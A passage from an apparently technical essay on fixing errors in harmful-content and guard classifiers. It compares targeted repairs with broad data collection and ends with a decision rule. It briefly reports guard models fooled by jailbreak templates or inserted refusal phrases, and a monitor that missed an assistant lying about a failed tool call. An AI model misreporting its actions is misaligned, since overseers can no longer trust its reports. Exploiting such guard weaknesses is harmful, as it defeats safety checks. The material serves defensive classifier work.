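| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four rows, the pairs reduced misses and increased false positives. This looks like displacement, but a lower effective threshold would have the same result, and Sen and colleagues did not compare the classifiers at matched rates. In the last row, the average of the two error rates was 44.5% without the pairs and 45% with them, so the repair may have only shifted the scores. In the first two rows, the average fell by 6.5 and 5 points, so those classifiers probably improved.

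The false positives for sexism occurred even though the only edited texts in that training set were harmless. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because many edits changed the word for the group, as when "women can't drive" becomes "beginners can't drive" (an invented example). Since that word is the only difference between the two sentences, the classifier would learn to treat "women" as the sign of sexism. It would then flag harmless sentences about women, possibly including women's reports of sexism they have experienced.

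Their other results support this. Classifiers trained only on edits to the group words had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. Mixing in other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the false positives for hate speech without lowering F1. The one clear success in the table was that the classifier trained on the hate speech edits correctly passed sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". This also fits, because more than half of those edits changed words that express feelings.

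A useful pair of examples keeps the suspected shortcut and changes whether the text is harmful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector of harmful prompts flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts when they were inside a jailbreak template. After the researchers added harmless prompts in that template to the training data, the detector flagged none of the provocative ones and still caught every harmful prompt, with or without the template. The tests used the same template as the added training data, so a new template might still cause false alarms.

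Pairs also need correct labels. Teams increasingly use one model to edit the examples and another to check them, and the checker sometimes approves an edit that changed the wrong thing. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes using photographs of land birds and water birds. Varying the background in the training photographs, so that a classifier could not use it to identify the bird, raised accuracy on the hardest group of photographs from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited photographs showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, accuracy on that group was 63.4%, slightly worse than with no repair.

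### When several shortcuts support the same verdict

Correcting a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can expose its reliance on another. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to make a toxicity classifier rely less on swear words. They trained it alongside a simple model that only counted swear words, which pushed the classifier towards other evidence, and then discarded the simple model. In another version, the simple model also counted slurs and neutral words for minority groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

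| Training | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless tweets with neutral group words flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7% | 10.2% | 94.2% |
| Less reliance on swear words | 43.7% | 14.0% | 89.7% |
| Less reliance on all listed words | 44.6% | 11.2% | 90.4% |

The first repair removed about a third of the false positives on swearing but raised the false positive rate on neutral group words by almost four points. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by one or two points, so the rise is probably real. The broader repair reduced the false positives on swearing by nearly as much and may have moved fewer errors elsewhere, though three runs are too few to be sure. Both repairs lowered overall accuracy by about four points, partly because swear words are real evidence of toxicity.

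Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same problem in image classifiers. Their UrbanCars dataset contains photographs of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background, the object, or both were unusual for that type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other.

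Alavi tested several methods on the same dataset, including Just Train Twice, which trains a classifier, finds the training examples it gets wrong and retrains with more weight on those. This is similar to collecting more examples like the ones a classifier got wrong. The method raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the gap for unusual backgrounds, but it widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

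Alavi's mathematical model shows how this can happen even if the classifier does not start relying more on the second shortcut. Each feature in the model has a fixed weight. The classifier adds the weight if the feature points to the correct label, subtracts it if the feature points to the wrong one, and gets the answer right if the total is above zero. Suppose that a message's content has a weight of 1, its vocabulary 3 and its format 1.5, and that a repair then reduces the vocabulary weight to zero.

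| Harmless message | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, ordinary format | 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5, passed | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, passed |
| Alarming word, ordinary format | 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, flagged | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, passed |
| Ordinary words, format common in attacks | 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, passed | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, flagged |
| Alarming word, format common in attacks | 1 − 3 − 1.5 = −3.5, flagged | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, flagged |

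After the repair, the model classifies the second kind of message correctly but gets the third kind wrong. The format's weight hasn't changed, but ordinary words no longer outweigh it. Alavi proves that in this model a group goes from right to wrong exactly when its total before the repair was above zero and no larger than the weight the repair removed. The lowest total in the table rises from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi also proves that the worst case never gets worse as a team repairs more shortcuts. The team doesn't have to repair every shortcut, because the model classifies all messages correctly once the content outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

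The predictions held up fairly well in Alavi's experiments, even though real networks are more complicated. In the bird photographs, the two shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Repairing only the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Repairing only the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading. Repairing both raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

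The effect was much larger with more shortcuts. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs and repaired four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on photographs where only some of the other four were misleading. So repairing several shortcuts made the classifier more vulnerable to the ones left out.

As in the invoice example, redundancy also hides the remaining shortcuts from a test that only checks verdicts. When Alavi changed one of the eight shortcuts at a time, this test found none of them in three of five runs, but measuring the change in the classifier's score found all eight. After a repair, a team should therefore repeat its controlled edits on the new classifier and compare scores as well as verdicts. It should also look for shortcuts it doesn't already know, because *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts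 can lead a model to use unknown ones. The effects of a repair can vary between datasets, as when Fomin's removal of dataset directions from a probe helped on one collection of attacks and hurt on another.

### Retraining, patching and correcting the data

Training an existing classifier only on examples of its errors can make it lose abilities it already had. In their later study, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared this approach with training on ordinary data and functional tests together from the start. The table shows accuracy on ordinary data, excluding functional tests.

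| Training | Sentiment of film reviews | Paraphrased questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary data, then functional tests only | 82.3% | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Both together from the start | 91.3% | 91.9% | 85.5% |

After the targeted repair, the reading-comprehension model passed roughly 90% of the functional tests it had been trained for but could answer almost none of the ordinary questions. A team that tested only the repaired cases would have concluded that the repair worked.

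The damage came mainly from leaving ordinary data out of the patch. The most reliable approach the researchers tried was patching with a mixture of ordinary data and functional tests, which lowered accuracy on ordinary data by only about 1.2 points, averaged over the three tasks and all training methods. Patching can still fail to remove the original errors, as it did with InjecGuard, where retraining from scratch removed far more false alarms.

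*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in a repair for guard models. Some guards judge a harmful answer to be harmless if a typical refusal phrase is inserted at its start. The repair identifies the internal components responsible and switches them off, using 300 examples where the inserted phrase reverses the verdict. It also uses 150 ordinary examples, half refusals and half compliant answers, so that the guard can still recognise a real refusal. The researchers also test the cue phrases on a second dataset, which is the right way to check whether the repair depends on the first.

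If the labels are wrong, correcting them is likely to work better than training the classifier to ignore a feature. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches for African American English, which toxicity classifiers flag too often, partly because annotators do too. They took tweets labelled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. If a classifier classified the new version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of the 8,260 labels.

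They tested the classifiers on tweets from the same dataset and on tweets from another source, whose authors had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | Gap between Black and white authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Less reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Only the third of the data that was hardest to learn | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
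| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Training on the hardest examples appeared to help on the first test but made almost no difference on the second. Only correcting the labels clearly improved both results. The correction method is crude, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the 50 changed labels they checked. They warn against using GPT-3's translations in a real system and recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets. Still, the comparison suggests that a repair aimed at the actual cause is more likely to carry over to new data.

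### Choosing groups that more data can help

A team can estimate displacement before it pays for a large amount of new data. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, do this by dividing labelled data into groups of similar texts and picking those with high error rates. They split each group in half, add one half to the training data, retrain and calculate two numbers:

generalisation = accuracy on the other half after retraining − accuracy on it before

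interference = accuracy on all validation data before retraining − accuracy on it after

A group is worth repairing if generalisation is high and interference is close to zero or negative. If both are near zero, the classifier either has enough data from that group already or can't learn from it.

Both numbers are needed because a group can score well on generalisation while causing even more interference. On a sentiment task, groups in which every text had the same label averaged 13 points of generalisation and 19 points of interference. He and colleagues attribute both to the unbalanced labels. Training on such a group pushes the classifier towards one answer, much as the shifted threshold did in the invented example. Groups with mixed labels averaged only about one point of generalisation but caused no interference.

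The researchers also used the method to reject an entire dataset of question pairs from Quora. Every way of grouping the data had high interference, and a trial with new data brought no clear benefit. When the researchers read the examples, they found that people had labelled similar pairs inconsistently. Before collecting a full set of new examples, they had learned that they needed to correct the labels.

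For the groups that passed, 12 people labelled sentences written by GPT-3, and the researchers kept those the classifier had got wrong. Average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.0% in the two weak sentiment groups, and from 60.6% to 64.9% in ten weak groups from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Overall accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points on the sentiment task (about two of 436 test sentences) and 0.16 on the other (about eight of 4,908). These gains are small, but they are good evidence that the repair did no harm elsewhere.

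The same amount of data produced by paraphrasing existing examples, which adds very little variety, did much worse. On the second task, accuracy fell to 53.3% in the weak groups the repair was meant to help. It also fell outside those groups, and overall accuracy dropped from 93.5% to 86.5%.

### When displacement is worth accepting

A repair can be acceptable even if it moves some errors elsewhere, because missed threats and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Missing a threat may do far more harm than wrongly flagging a joke, so a team could reasonably accept several extra false alarms for each additional threat the classifier catches.

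Whether catching more harm justifies more false positives also depends on how common harm is, because false negatives occur only on harmful inputs and false positives only on harmless ones. In the study by Sen and colleagues, the hate speech classifier's false negative rate on tweets fell by 20 points and its false positive rate rose by 7.

| Share of tweets that are hateful | Extra hateful tweets caught | Extra harmless tweets flagged | False alarms per extra catch |
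|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 630 | about 3 |
| 1% | 20 | 693 | about 35 |

At 10%, most services would probably accept the trade-off. At 1%, they would accept it only if they considered a missed tweet about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the service handles flagged posts. If it deletes them, a false alarm silences someone, but if it sends them to a reviewer, a false alarm mostly takes up the reviewer's time. Dixon and colleagues point out that if reviewers read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, a biased classifier could get harmless comments about gay people published sooner than others.

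This argument justifies a repair only if the team could not have made the same trade, or a better one, by moving the old classifier's threshold, which takes little effort and is easy to undo. Some trades are also almost never worth making. For example, some probes for Gemini caught every long attack but flagged up to 82% of harmless long inputs.

Averaging the harm from errors also hides who is harmed. The extra false positives in Sen's study were harmless posts that mention women or minorities, and the people who write such posts are often members of those groups. A service could lower the total harm by making moderation worse for people it already treats badly. It helps to set limits for each group before running the tests, such as allowing no group's false positive rate to rise by more than two percentage points. A team that has already paid for a repair will find it easy to argue that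 the displaced errors don't matter.

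## When adding data without a diagnosis is the better choice

Adding broad, varied data without a diagnosis makes sense when labels are cheap, when the errors have many small causes, or when an ongoing attack leaves no time to investigate. In published comparisons, undirected collection does better than one might expect, but few of these comparisons involve safety classifiers and none tests a full diagnosis.

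### The case for broad collection

Diagnosis takes time from people who understand both the policy and the classifier, and they can easily be wrong. In Johnson's experiment with photographs, more than a quarter of the testable explanations that people drew from Domino's groups were false. A team that acts on a false explanation spends effort on the investigation and then on data that do not help.

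A targeted repair also fixes only the causes someone has found. Alavi showed that repairing some shortcuts can leave a classifier more vulnerable to the others. Data from many sources can weaken shortcuts that nobody suspects, because a quirk that predicts harm in one source is unlikely to predict it in all.

Some developers of guard models now train on tens of millions of examples. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes training on about 54.1 million from a wide range of sources. The sources used different labelling conventions, and the paper calls reconciling them a central challenge.

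Even a broad dataset covers only what its collectors included. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on 85,164 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from training. The guard model alone caught an average of 39% of these failures. In the training data, an assistant's calls to outside tools had always succeeded and been harmless, so the guard passed a conversation in which the assistant lied about a failed call. Adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data raised the average to 45%.

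### Collecting examples that fool the classifier

A team can pay people to fool a classifier, which can reveal its errors without explaining them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this with a hate speech classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. In each of four rounds, trained annotators wrote about 10,000 entries, some hateful and some harmless, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. The share of attempts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, even though the annotators were becoming more skilled. Accuracy on the HateCheck test suite rose from 60% to 95%.

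Only the first round involved no diagnosis. In the second, the researchers gave annotators a list of 22 kinds of content that earlier research had found difficult for such classifiers. From that round on, half of the entries were versions of other entries with small edits that reversed their labels. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries as the researchers added each round to the training data.

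| Training data | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| With round 1 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| With all four rounds | 76.8 | 72.9 |

Round 2 raised the scores by about 8 points, while round 1, which was of similar size, raised them by only 1 to 3. Part of the difference may come from the edited pairs, which also appear in both test sets. Even so, the largest gain came when annotators knew something about how these classifiers fail. The HateCheck result is not fully independent, because HateCheck tests many of the weaknesses on the list.

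This kind of collection is also expensive. Vidgen's group employed 20 annotators over four months and needed experts to supervise them. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, report that individual annotators run out of ideas. For their German dataset of about 11,000 examples, combining several ways of helping annotators worked best.

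Comparing datasets of equal size shows what a team loses by collecting only errors. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers asked for ones that a classifier would mark as safe, and 3,000 from another set of crowdworkers asked only for offensive messages. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages.

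| Messages added to the training data | Test messages written to fool a classifier | Ordinary test messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| 3,000 ordinary | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| 3,000 that fooled a classifier | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The original classifier's score is zero by design, because it had let through every offensive message in that test. Training on messages that fooled a classifier helped most against people trying to evade it, but lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by five points, compared with about one point for training on ordinary messages. The larger loss might be acceptable for a service that faces determined attackers, but probably not for one that moderates everyday discussion.

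*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result after randomly assigning workers to the two methods. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind and worse on varied questions from other sources.

A team with a small budget also has some reason to start with ordinary, varied examples. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), workers wrote 550 examples per round for 20 rounds, for models that judge whether a statement follows from a passage. Ordinary collection gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, or 2,200 examples. By the end, models trained on examples written against a regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. The study used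 only ten passages, so ordinary examples might remain the better choice for much longer when training a safety classifier.

### When there is no time to investigate

Speed is the best reason to add data first. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied what a company can do after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. They had a language model generate many similar examples, then fine-tuned a guard model on these and harmless queries. The guard then blocked most attacks of the same kinds and, less reliably, most attacks from variants it had not seen. It refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

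Nobody had to work out why the guard had missed the originals. The rise in refusals was small, but it may be an underestimate because the harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. A team that responds in this way should measure false positives on its own traffic soon afterwards.

### Directed and undirected collection at the same budget

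The clearest comparison at equal budget involves networks that process images, mostly for use in cars. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a method that groups a network's misclassified images by visual similarity. SAFE then selects new, unlabelled images that resemble each group, which people label for retraining. The researchers compared SAFE with choosing new images at random and with using only images the network got wrong, at similar set sizes. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

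| Task | Before retraining | Random images | Misclassified images | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 95.23% | 96.74% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 91.65% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 66.73% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 72.02% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 92.63% | 93.47% |
| Object detection | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

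SAFE beat random selection on every task, by 0.5 to 5.3 points. But on the last four tasks, random selection gave 84% to 96% of SAFE's improvement. Using only misclassified images, the usual response to errors, did worse than random selection on four of the six tasks.

The comparison also favours SAFE because SAFE formed its groups from errors on the test set, chose new images that resembled them, and then measured accuracy on the same test set. A fresh test set would probably show a smaller advantage.

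In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (October 2026), Dobhal and Singh found no advantage from targeting new training data. Their models outline camouflaged animals in photographs. They divided unlabelled photographs into 75 groups and added 1,000 generated images, aimed either at the groups where the model was least certain or at random. Over eight runs of each, the targeted version scored 0.0024 higher than the random one on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the variation between runs. Aiming at the groups with the most actual test errors did no better. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it detected a gap of about 0.02 between the targeted version and a baseline that the researchers expected to be clearly worse.

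This result is serious evidence against buying data for the weakest slices, but weaker evidence against diagnosing errors first, because the researchers knew where the errors were but not what caused them. More images for a weak group will not help if they don't show what the model needs to learn.

### The nearest evidence on safety classifiers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a repair based on a diagnosis with broad data collection on a safety classifier at equal labelling cost. The closest is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), which concerns hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. It tested four methods of active learning, in which the classifier's outputs determine which comments to label next. With up to 530 labels, none reliably beat random selection. The method that chose the comments the classifier was least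 certain about finished 0.2 to 2.6 F1 points ahead of random selection with human labels, but with labels from GPT-5.2 it finished sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

The researchers had already filtered the comments down to those about immigration, which left less for active learning to add. It helped more in *LLM on a Budget* (2025), where one simple linear classifier of public comments needed 875 actively selected labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 2,075 random ones. Active learning doesn't identify the causes of errors either, so neither result shows how much a diagnosis helps. *SafetyPairs* (2025) comes closer to showing this. Adding minimally edited safe images to very small training sets improved its image guards, but it also made the training sets larger, which may explain some of the improvement.

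Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 25,000 comments. Training on GPT-5.2's labels gave F1 scores 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than training on the human labels for three of four models, and 2.2 points lower for the fourth. At these prices, a few days of an expert's time cost more than all the labels.

Yet the researchers had first fixed an unclear question. Annotators in a pilot barely agreed on whether a comment was hostile to immigrants (a kappa of 0.175), so the researchers asked separately whether it refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. With 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, asking two questions instead of one raised F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points. GPT-5.2 still marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did. Such comments were too rare to affect the overall scores, but collecting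 more labels from the same model would repeat the mistake.

### A budget of 10,000 labels

In this invented example, trained reviewers charge $5 a label, a team has $50,000, and its classifier makes 1,000 errors a week. Spending the whole budget on broad data provides 10,000 labels and removes 200 of the weekly errors. Each extra label helps a little less than the one before, so 8,000 labels remove 170 errors and 5,000 remove 120.

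The team could instead spend $10,000, the price of 2,000 labels, on a diagnosis. It would then buy 3,000 examples aimed at the suspected cause and 5,000 broad ones. If the diagnosis is right, the repair removes 70% of the errors with that cause, and the broad data remove 12% of the rest. If it is wrong, the 3,000 targeted examples do nothing. The average result is:

errors removed = 120 + 580 × (share of errors with the cause) × (chance that the diagnosis is right)

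| Share of errors with the cause | Errors removed if the diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right | With an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 149 | 166 |
| 20% | 178 | 213 |
| 40% | 236 | 306 |

Broad collection removes 200 errors. Diagnosis removes more only when the share of errors due to the cause, multiplied by the chance of identifying that cause correctly, exceeds about 14%. If that chance is 70%, the cause must account for at least a fifth of the errors. A cause behind only 10% of them isn't worth pursuing even if the team is certain to identify it, because the repair would remove 178 errors, fewer than broad collection would.

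A chance between 50% and 80% is plausible but hard to estimate precisely. Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 doctoral students images from SAFE's groups, and 89% of answers identified the right shared property after five images and 74% after fifteen. The students chose from a list that contained the right answer, and the property the images share may not be the cause of the errors.

Testing the suspected cause before buying the targeted data improves the average result. Suppose the $10,000 includes a controlled test that always detects a wrong diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the team can then use all 8,000 remaining labels for broad collection. With a 20% share and a 50% chance, the average rises from 178 to 203, slightly better than broad collection alone.

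The choice also depends on label prices. At the prices Hakimi's group paid, 10,000 labels would cost about $830 from crowdworkers or $11 from GPT-5.2, so a diagnosis would have to be extremely quick to cost as little. But *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) notes that safety labels need specialised judgment, often from trained reviewers, and cost substantially more than general text labels. The example also assumes that new data can repair the errors. If the main cause is a bad threshold or a consistent labelling mistake, broad collection will remove far fewer than 200 errors.

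### A decision rule

1. If the classifier is missing a serious attack now, add generated variants and harmless examples at once. Keep some of the original misses out of training so that the team can investigate them later.
2. Otherwise, begin with a quick label check by blindly relabelling about 100 errors and as many correct verdicts. If the annotators often contradict the old labels or each other, the team should correct the labels or the policy before it buys any data. It should also check the threshold on current traffic.
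3. If the labels hold up, sort the errors by type. When no type accounts for more than about a fifth of them, collect broadly, with harmful and harmless examples from every source.
4. If one type is larger but reliable labels are cheap, collect broadly anyway and diagnose the errors that remain.
5. If one type is larger and labels are expensive, diagnose it, and buy targeted data only after a controlled test supports the suspected cause.
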